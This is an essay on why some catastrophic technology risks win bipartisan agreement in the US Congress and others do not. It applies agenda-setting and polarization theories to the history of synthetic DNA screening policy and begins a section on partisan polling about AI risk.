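# Why Some Catastrophic Technology Risks Win Bipartisan Agreement and Others Stay Contested

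## How a risk reaches the political agenda and how parties come to divide over it

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a society permanently losing its ability to govern itself. American politicians have treated the catastrophic risks of modern technologies very differently. Republicans and Democrats have written laws together on some, argued for decades over others, and expressed concern about still others without passing any laws. Political science research on two topics is relevant to this difference. Agenda-setting theory covers how a problem first gets officials' attention, and other work covers how parties end up on opposite sides of a question.

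Two bipartisan efforts in the U.S. Senate in 2026 had different results. In January Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require companies that make DNA to order to check their orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Later that year Klobuchar was also negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. By December Congress had still not passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

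The same Democrat was involved in both cases, and the DNA bill went to the committee that Cruz chairs, so neither one senator's willingness to deal nor one committee's habits can explain the difference. The difference is also easy to overstate, because introducing a bill together commits only the two senators who do it.

### What counts as agreement

Bipartisan agreement means support from most of each party. Evidence of it can come from opinion polls, from votes and cosponsors in Congress (a cosponsor is a member who signs on to a colleague's bill), and from laws that stay in force after the other party takes power. A risk can have bipartisan agreement by one of these measures but not another.

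A risk can have bipartisan support among voters without having it in Congress, and apparent agreement in Congress doesn't guarantee that a law will last. In a hypothetical case, a bill would require operators of large dams to test their downstream sirens every year. Polls show that 81 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans like the idea, but 58 of the bill's 60 House cosponsors are Democrats because Republican leaders distrust the agency that would run the tests. In another version of the case, hardly anyone has heard of the sirens and most people polled answer "don't know." Congress appears unanimous because the Senate passes the bill one evening without a recorded vote, but the funding expires four years later and nobody renews it.

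An issue is polarized when opinion or votes split along party lines. "Contested" is broader and covers any unresolved dispute, including one within a party. Two wings of the Republican Party can fight over a bill for years without the issue being polarized.

### How a problem gets officials' attention

Officials can work seriously on only a few problems at a time, and those problems make up the political agenda. Most problems, including some very grave ones, are not on it.

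John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of how problems reach the political agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organizations from 1972, in which people look for problems to fit existing solutions about as often as they look for solutions to existing problems. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, analysts and officials develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, interest-group pressure and the public mood.

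The streams occasionally meet when an accident or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period when action is possible. Someone who already has a proposal, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, then attaches it to the current problem and to politicians who need a response. Most windows close without action because attention tends to move to another subject before anyone can design a remedy from scratch. Multiple streams theory therefore predicts that a risk is much more likely to lead to a law, rather than just hearings, if a remedy has already been worked out. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, as summarized by Signé, try to predict which proposals have a chance. They look for proposals that are technically feasible, fit prevailing values, cost an acceptable amount and face limited organized opposition.

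A proposal can also reach the agenda without passing. Later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, where a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, where the proposal faces vetoes, party numbers and bargaining. In a 2024 revision, which Signé also covers, the political scientist Øvald argues that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, with the content left to a later round of coalition building among different people. Congress's handling of AI in 2026 fits this account rather well. AI was plainly on the agenda by mid-September, but the senators had not secured a decision. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterm elections as essentially shut, with a few senators still trying.

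The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that almost any law looks, afterwards, like a meeting of three streams. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and acknowledge a standing complaint that its users define the same terms differently. The theory helps explain a law only if researchers can describe each stream before the outcome is known. For a technology risk, that means asking, for instance, whether a draft standard existed before the accident.

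Kingdon explains moments of change better than the long periods without it, which is where Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started. Their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) grew out of a proposal. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991) laid out the argument through eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and civilian nuclear power. A policy subsystem, made up of the committees, agencies, firms and experts who normally deal with a subject, handles it day to day. A subsystem can keep a subject to itself for decades as long as the public shares a favorable policy image, meaning a common understanding of what the thing is and whether it is good. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter." Two decades and billions of dollars later, they were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous. Once the image changed, critics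 could find other committees and other levels of government willing to hear them, and an arrangement that had looked unassailable broke down.

Baumgartner and Jones expect policy to change very little for long periods and then a lot at once. When a new technology arrives amid enthusiasm, they argue, its supporters build institutions that go on protecting it after the enthusiasm fades. They coded press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data over much of the twentieth century, which is stronger evidence than most agenda research has. Still, a change in how an issue is understood is easier to recognize in hindsight than to forecast.

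Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In a 1972 article on environmental politics, he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. First, a problem exists but few people notice it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and becomes confident that the country can solve it. Third, people realize what solving it would cost. Fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets more attention than it did before its discovery but much less than at the peak. On this view, a window for action can close even without opposition.

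Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the cycle that Downs had described from impressions, using 2,071 recorded creations, replacements and abolitions of federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the environment, then a new area, 67 percent of all the activity fell in the 1970s. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The measure is crude, because governments can reorganize agencies without changing policy and vice versa, but the lasting increase makes sense. An agency created during a burst of concern has staff and clients with reasons to keep the subject on the agenda. A catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to keep getting attention if the initial alarm produces an organization.

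The alarm often comes from a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term, and Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in the 1990s so that researchers could test it. Birkland calls an event a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand which events will matter, if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, concentrates that harm on some place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at nearly the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, notes that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open more often after experience with a problem has accumulated. The 1989 wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings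 repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is bitterly divided and each side promotes its own version of the problem. Birkland therefore predicts that an event will change policy when its cause is clear, organized groups are ready to use it and the subject is not already bitterly contested.

Catastrophic risks are an awkward fit for the idea of a focusing event, because policy is supposed to prevent the full-scale event. Birkland's definition allows for events that only reveal a danger, so a near miss might qualify, but people can more easily dispute what it revealed. Some catastrophes also develop too slowly to qualify. DeLeo and his co-authors concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months, yet it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press.

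### How parties end up on opposite sides

These theories explain attention. They have much less to offer on whether an issue will have two sides, or which party will take which.

In a 1963 article, Donald Stokes distinguished position issues from valence issues. He was arguing against the idea, from an earlier book by Downs, that parties compete by choosing where to stand on a line from left to right. On a position issue, such as abortion, people want opposite things. On a valence issue, such as reducing corruption, nearly everyone shares the goal, and the parties compete over which is more likely to achieve it.

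By this test, every catastrophic risk looks like a valence issue. No party wants smallpox released or AI systems that nobody can control. The shared goal therefore can't by itself explain why one risk gets a law and another doesn't. The disagreement must be about something else, usually the means or whether the danger is real. Baumgartner and Jones planned a chapter titled "Politics without Opponents" on drug abuse and child abuse, the nearest thing to pure valence politics. They pointed out that even on these issues, the proposed remedies ranged from education and treatment to criminal punishment.

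A remedy can become partisan through its association with other issues. John Petrocik's theory of issue ownership, from a 1996 article on presidential elections, holds that voters consider each party more competent on certain subjects, such as Democrats on social welfare and Republicans on taxes and defense. Candidates then try to focus the campaign on the subjects their own party owns. Neither party owns a new technology at first, but that changes once people connect it to a subject that one of them does own. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists this kind of connection among four "partisan triggers" in early state AI lawmaking. If this is right, a danger that officials treat as a matter of national defense should divide Congress less than the same danger treated as a matter of consumer protection, where the parties already disagree about regulation.

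Voters mostly learn which side to take from party cues, their leaders' signals about where the party stands. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that the effect of these cues depends on whether the leaders agree. When they do, the people in both parties who follow politics most closely are the most likely to hold the shared view. When the leaders split, those same people move furthest apart, because they hear the cues most clearly and know which ones to reject. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly to see whether their views or their choice of candidate changed first. Even when an issue became prominent, few people switched to the candidate who agreed with them about it. More often they kept their candidate and adopted the candidate's view.

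Similar poll numbers among Republicans and Democrats on a new technology may reflect a settled consensus, or only that no political leader has yet given voters a position to follow. In the second case, the agreement can disappear within months.

How strongly party cues influence voters probably varies by country. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites the political scientist Holmberg, who found that Swedish voters followed their parties' representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. Holmberg also thought that opinion was formed more from the top down in Europe than in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI and found that academics alone had written 31 of them and politicians 14. Voters get few party cues on subjects that politicians leave to academics.

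Members of Congress take their strongest cue from the president. Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators split more along party lines once the president took up an issue. Her book *Beyond Ideology* (2009) argues that a president's success helps the president's party at the next election, so members of the other party have reason to resist even proposals they might otherwise like. Presidents may simply take up issues that would have divided the parties anyway, so the finding is most convincing on subjects such as space exploration, where senators split by party despite having no obvious ideological disagreement.

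Lee's mechanism, in which a president who wants something gives the other party a reason to oppose it, doesn't cover a president who wants nothing done. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported both a lack of consensus on AI and President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. A president who opposes action puts pressure mostly on senators of his own party, and the likely result is a bill that stalls without a party-line vote.

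### Whether attention helps

Kingdon and Birkland treat attention as necessary and scarce. A rival view holds that attention gets in the way of agreement, and that Congress agrees most easily on issues with low salience, meaning those to which voters give little weight compared with others. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias made this case in a 2021 essay about what they called "Secret Congress," the steady run of bipartisan laws on subjects that few voters follow. Neither party gains from a fight that nobody is watching, and members can trade with the other side without having to answer for it at home. If this explains why a bill on mail-order DNA can have sponsors from both parties, then its backers would do well to keep quiet about it, and people who try to make AI risk a leading political issue are hurting their own cause.

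It is hard to tell whether low public attention helps parties agree or whether agreement keeps attention low. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) carried an argument by the political scientist Danny Hayes that journalists struggle to make a compelling story out of consensus. Agreement would then keep an issue obscure, and a count of bipartisan laws passed with little public attention would look the same in either case. Low attention may also favor industry. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), found that organized business tends to get its way on matters the public ignores, so a law passed with little notice may be one that the industry was content to accept.

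Research by Daniel Schiff that Signé reviews found that congressional interest in AI followed public interest on social media when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Attention may help before the parties have taken sides and hurt afterwards, which would explain why the Exxon Valdez spill and the school shootings had different effects. This guess fits two examples and needs testing on others.

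### The candidate explanations

Together, these theories offer eight explanations for why the parties agree on some catastrophic risks and not others. The histories of synthetic DNA, AI, the ozone layer, Soviet nuclear weapons and pandemics can help test them, though with so few cases, several explanations will often fit the same case.

1. Somebody had a specific, affordable remedy ready before the window opened. If this is right, alarm without a draft proposal should fade into hearings.
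2. A focusing event made the danger visible and its cause clear. Agreement that came without any such event would count against this.
3. The danger has a chokepoint, a step that every route to the harm must pass and that few actors control. Lawmakers can then regulate a handful of firms or sites and leave everyone else alone.
4. The firms that would bear the cost accept the rule, or at least fail to organize against it. Here one has to look at what the industry stood to gain, since a company may welcome a rule that binds its cheaper competitors.
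5. The risk has a settled home in an existing policy subsystem, with agencies and experts whom both parties trust. A risk that spreads over many committees should fare worse.
6. The parties share a view of the means as well as the goal, because the remedy stays clear of older quarrels over regulation and of subjects that one party owns.
7. Party leaders have sent no opposing cues, and the president has neither claimed the issue nor blocked it. If so, agreement should weaken soon after a president gets involved, even where nothing about the danger has changed.
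8. Few people are watching. This is the one explanation under which more public concern makes a law less likely, so it collides directly with the second.

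## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can design a stretch of DNA on a computer and order the physical molecule from a company by mail. Almost all of them use this service for ordinary work on medicines, crops and basic research, but it could also supply part of a dangerous virus. Under a safeguard called synthesis screening, the supplier checks the sequence against a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is before filling an order for synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA. (Official documents call both molecules "nucleic acids.") Senators from both parties have asked for screening, the largest suppliers mostly accept it, and both the Biden and Trump administrations tried to impose it, but by December 2026 Congress had still not written it into law.

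### Twenty years of voluntary checks

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. Virologists weren't much surprised, since they had known for two decades that DNA copies of the polio genome were infectious. But the paper changed the policy debate, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by three RAND researchers. Guarding the laboratories that kept a virus would no longer be enough. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, told *The New York Times* that they meant the work as a warning about terrorists.

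Congress reacted quickly and clumsily. In December 2004 it made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered vaccinia, the related virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that an innocent shipment might make them accomplices. The law banned something hardly anyone could do at the time, and it did not require suppliers to check orders.

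In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. The piece was harmless, 78 letters from a genome of about 185,000, but suppliers probably took the story as a warning about what would happen to their business if somebody used their product to do harm. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to get sensible rules in place before anything bad happened. They did not consider the 2004 law sensible. They worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteer labor and eventually became inactive.

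In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended that officials write common screening standards, make them mandatory, and make federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that met them. The agencies that considered the advice in 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easy to revise and didn't need a new regulator. In 2024, and again in 2026, the White House adopted roughly the policy the board had recommended.

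While the agencies drafted guidance, the suppliers disagreed over how much to spend on checking orders. A group of German firms wrote a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches. In July 2009 two larger firms, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check. Critics thought it weaker, and the two firms withdrew the proposal by September. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check every sequence and customer, have an expert review any match with a dangerous pathogen, and keep records for eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its own guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants, and some in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than they already met.

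That guidance stood for 13 years. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, reported in 2015 that suppliers widely followed it. The institute also pointed out that federal grantees bought so much of the DNA that a condition on their grants would give suppliers a strong reason to comply. Officials began a review in 2018, the year a Canadian team published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review lapsed, then restarted in August 2020. HHS published new guidance in October 2023. It covered RNA, shorter sequences, and benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

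### Two presidents, two orders

The first binding screening requirement came from an executive order on artificial intelligence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, included a section that treated the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk. The order led to the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, released in April 2024 and revised that September. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, scientists receiving federal life-science money would have to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers certified their own compliance. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

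President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). This put the framework's legal standing in doubt, though he had not singled out the DNA provisions. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave his science office 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. The order also called for stronger enforcement and for a strategy, due in November 2025, to extend screening to buyers without federal funding, which on paper went further than Biden's policy.

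Biden combined screening with rules on AI, which Republicans were about to deregulate. Trump combined it with new limits on risky virus research, which scientists were already fighting over. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit that campaigns for screening, welcomed the screening provisions in Trump's order but warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans from disease.

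The 90 days ran out in August 2025 with no replacement, so researchers had to guess which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues heard from some who believed the framework had cancelled the 2023 guidance, which would have left them with no rules once the framework was gone. The RAND authors thought it more likely that the 2023 guidance had survived.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House released the replacement, NSTM-6 (formally the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening), on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week later, describes how the policy works.

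Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from an "Adherent Supplier." HHS keeps the public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff.

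To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also confirm its customers' identities and keep its records for at least eight years. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. Makers of benchtop synthesizers must build them so that they run only jobs a verified screener has authorized, with a limited exception for offline use.

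According to NTI, the penalties fall on the buyer. A grantee that violates the requirements can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Because compliance affects federal payments, the government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. The requirements are phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

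NIST's role is the largest change from 2024. The institute will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners and suppliers, so a supplier's own assurance will no longer be enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls this real progress. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has long warned about synthetic DNA, also welcomed the policy, though he expects it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers.

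### The bills in Congress

The Cotton-Klobuchar bill before the U.S. Senate, S. 3741, would apply to any company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to anyone who sells them synthesis machines, regardless of who pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Federal auditors would test suppliers at random, and the attorney general could sue violators.

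The bill also includes provisions for members who dislike regulation. Established institutions such as universities could get faster review, clearly harmless products could skip the customer check, and the White House science office would have to plan how to merge overlapping biosafety rules. NIST would run a "sandbox," a protected setting for trying out new biosecurity tools and ways of governing biotechnology. The two sponsors did not have to share a view of government to support the bill, and they gave somewhat different reasons for doing so. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton quotes him warning that "outdated federal policies" could hamstring American biotechnology and that bad actors could exploit it. Klobuchar talked about safety standards and bioweapons.

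A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). The table compares the Senate bill with the two executive policies.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Federally funded life scientists | Federally funded life scientists | Everyone in the United States |
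| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Customer checks | Legitimacy of buyers of dangerous sequences or synthesizers | Identity of customers | Identity and legitimacy |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years | No explicit duty |
| Proof that suppliers comply | Their own statement | NIST verification and testing | Audits and random tests |
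| Main penalty | Loss of access to federally funded customers | Loss of funding, up to 5 years' exclusion for buyers | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for a company |
| Start | Due 26 April 2025 | In full by October 2027 | Rules within a year of enactment |

### Does multiple streams explain the momentum?

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Both researchers work at Johns Hopkins and favor a mandate, but their list is public and easy to check.

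The 18 actions vary a lot in weight. Five are bills, none of which became law, and two of those are the same bill introduced in successive Congresses. Three are executive orders. Most of the others are strategies, commission reports, technical announcements and letters from members of Congress. Only the 2024 framework set purchasing conditions for people outside the government. The list also leaves out HHS's 2020 request for comments and its 2023 guidance, which Epstein and colleagues treat as milestones, so the jump after 2018 was less sudden than the totals suggest. The count is good evidence that officials were paying more attention, but weak evidence that they were making more decisions.

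Mehta and Hopkins explain the increase with Kingdon's three streams. The problem stream includes the reconstruction of pathogens, the coronavirus pandemic and the fear that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. In the policy stream, industry protocols became federal guidance and then executive orders. The politics stream includes intelligence assessments, which from 2022 regularly described bioweapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and the industry's willingness to accept rules. Mehta and Hopkins also mention an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals. Its discovery prompted warnings from Cotton and others and calls for tighter biosecurity.

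The history supports part of this explanation. As the theory requires, a usable remedy existed well before the burst of activity. But it had existed since 2006, when there was also a recognized problem and an alarming newspaper story, and these led to voluntary guidance four years later. A ready remedy and a focusing event were therefore not enough. The pandemic, the intelligence reports and AI later changed the politics at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

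AI can't have started the push for screening, because HHS reopened its guidance in August 2020 and published a draft in April 2022, well before Biden's AI order. AI probably sped up the work and brought screening more supporters. The multiple-streams account is also partly circular, since Mehta and Hopkins cite the increase in activity as evidence of the policy window that is supposed to explain it. A later version of the theory separates getting onto the agenda from reaching a decision. Under that version, screening had reached the agenda in Congress but was still waiting for a decision.

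Before 2026, bipartisan bills required less than the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening across the private sector. The Democrats Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey introduced a mandatory screening bill in 2023 without a Republican lead sponsor. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act had lead sponsors from both parties and directed NIST to write technical standards.

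### Why suppliers ask for a rule

Companies seldom ask Congress to regulate them, but Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), two of the largest suppliers, have endorsed the bill, as has the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Their reasons are partly commercial.

Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande (2026), in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, put the cost at about $15 per order. That cost has barely changed while DNA has become much cheaper, so screening makes up a growing share of the price. Most of the money goes to skilled staff who investigate flagged orders. If one rule applied to the whole market, firms that screen would no longer be at a price disadvantage.

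The suppliers have other reasons to want a federal rule. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed DNA companies and their customers, and nearly all of them said that the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Companies can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists can't tell which documents they need to get a flagged order released. Industry representatives also said that a near miss blamed on synthetic DNA could hurt the whole industry as badly as an actual attack. If that happens, a company that has followed a federal standard is in a better position in court and with the public.

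The industry wants screening rules to be federal. In 2021 a bill in the Maryland legislature would have required DNA suppliers to get a state certificate or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it, arguing that screening needed a federal rule rather than a patchwork of state ones, and the sponsors withdrew the bill (Epstein and colleagues). California did pass a law in 2022, but it only required the state university system to write purchasing guidelines.

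Regulation can also protect established firms from competition. A rule with a large fixed cost adds little to the cost of each order for a company with a million orders, but it may put a startup out of business. When established firms shape a rule to that end, it is called regulatory capture. Mehta and Hopkins take the risk seriously, because larger suppliers can comply more easily and stand to benefit. Four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the market for DNA in bulk, and two of them endorsed the Cotton-Klobuchar bill. Aclid, which also endorsed the bill, sells screening services and would gain customers from a mandate.

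Hovde and colleagues think regulatory capture is unlikely here. Free screening software is available, and large firms' economies of scale already keep newcomers out of the bulk market. Smaller companies mostly sell long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor part of the cost. Many suppliers already screen to serve federally funded scientists. The argument is reasonable, but two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for a mandate. Their claim that many in the industry want one rests on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out in favor. Suppliers that would rather not screen had little reason to talk to them.

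A mandate would probably benefit large American firms more by hurting suppliers that don't screen, some of them abroad, than by hurting small specialists. Anemone Franz and her two co-authors report that only one Chinese company had attested to following the federal framework, though Mehta and Hopkins note that the large Chinese supplier BGI belongs to the industry consortium and says it follows the consortium's rules. A mandate would make foreign suppliers pass an American inspection or give up American customers. In the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), Franz argued to conservative readers that a mandate protects domestic industry and doesn't handicap it. A Republican senator could easily repeat that argument because it makes the rule sound like trade policy.

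A badly written rule could hurt the big suppliers too. Cerles and colleagues report that IDT ships about 90,000 short custom pieces of DNA a day. At $15 each, checking them all separately would cost about $1.35 million a day. The actual cost would be far lower because customers can put many pieces in one order, but the example shows why companies that support a mandate still care a lot about its details.

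An analysis of the British market cited by Hovde and colleagues estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening returned about £3.50 in security benefits. The benefit estimate depends on guesses about how often rare disasters happen and how many of them screening would prevent. The costs are much easier to estimate and are small compared with those of a pandemic, which may be all most legislators need to know.

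### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), released a public letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to *Open Letter* (2026) in the biotechnology magazine GEN. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and signatures.

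The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, as did Meta's chief AI officer. In the DNA industry, the chief executives of Twist and the smaller producer Ansa Biotechnologies signed, as did the chief technology officer of ATUM. The smaller suppliers' signatures are some evidence against the theory that a mandate is a plan by the largest ones. David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, also signed, as did Endy and Esvelt.

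Several of the signers rarely agree with each other. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside AI executives whose claims he has criticized. The former officials include Gerald Parker, who ran White House biosecurity under Trump for part of 2025, and Beth Cameron, who held a similar post under Biden. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers chemist and persistent critic of risky virus research, signed alongside scientists who run virology laboratories.

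The signers wrote that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats was "genuinely mixed," but they saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. They also noted that the argument for screening is decades older than current AI systems. A person who thinks AI danger is exaggerated can therefore sign without changing their mind. AI companies also give up very little by asking for screening, because the rule would bind a different industry. Their signatures are better evidence that they worry about biological misuse than that they would accept equally strict rules for themselves.

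The letter differs from the Cotton-Klobuchar bill on two points. The signers want suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat to its source, which the bill does not explicitly require. They also encourage states to act, but to follow existing federal and industry guidelines so that their laws don't conflict. Legislators in New York and California had already introduced bills. On 24 June Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

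Voters have played little visible part in this. The people who agreed were senators, officials, company executives and specialists. That fits the "Secret Congress" theory and Culpepper's finding about business influence.

### Where the agreement stops

No federal statute requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal money, so it excludes companies and private individuals without it. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to Cerles and colleagues. Many suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to take on the cost. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI points out that the policy provides no way to enforce this.

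Hovde and colleagues cite experts who believe that about 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, while Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15 percent of suppliers worldwide screen at all. These figures could both be right if the few suppliers that screen receive most of the orders. In that case, voluntary screening has already achieved most of what it can, and the remaining unscreened orders go to many small sellers that the consortium never persuaded to screen.

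An executive policy is also easy to undo. In July 2025, two months after Trump's order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to put the requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations." The change of administration had already disrupted the requirement, which both presidents supported. It was due to start in April 2025 and will now be fully in force in October 2027, about two and a half years later. The delay arose because each president attached screening to his own order and because the framework's replacement came 15 months after its deadline. The strategy for privately funded buyers, due in November 2025, had not appeared when Epstein and colleagues published in June 2026.

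Funding is another weak point. NIST has to write standards, verify screening services and test suppliers within a year, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding." Endy, as quoted by 王, doubted the money would arrive.

Experts also disagree about how dangerous synthetic DNA is. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that thinks screening is largely for show, because institutions already supervise the laboratories that would use the DNA. A middle group values it mainly for protecting the industry from liability and disgrace. Others fear an engineered pandemic and want universal screening as soon as possible. The last two groups can support the same bill for different reasons. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but sees it as one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

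NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine their bills and get the result passed early in the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

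## What Republican and Democratic voters think about AI risk

Pollsters have questioned voters repeatedly about AI, unlike DNA screening, and have found that voters mostly don't split by party over AI risk, as is commonly assumed. Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about how dangerous AI is and whether it needs safeguards. They differ more over whether the government has done enough and which companies and countries to trust, and they differ most over President Trump.

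### Similar levels of worry

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in everyday life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. When Pew asked in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel that way.

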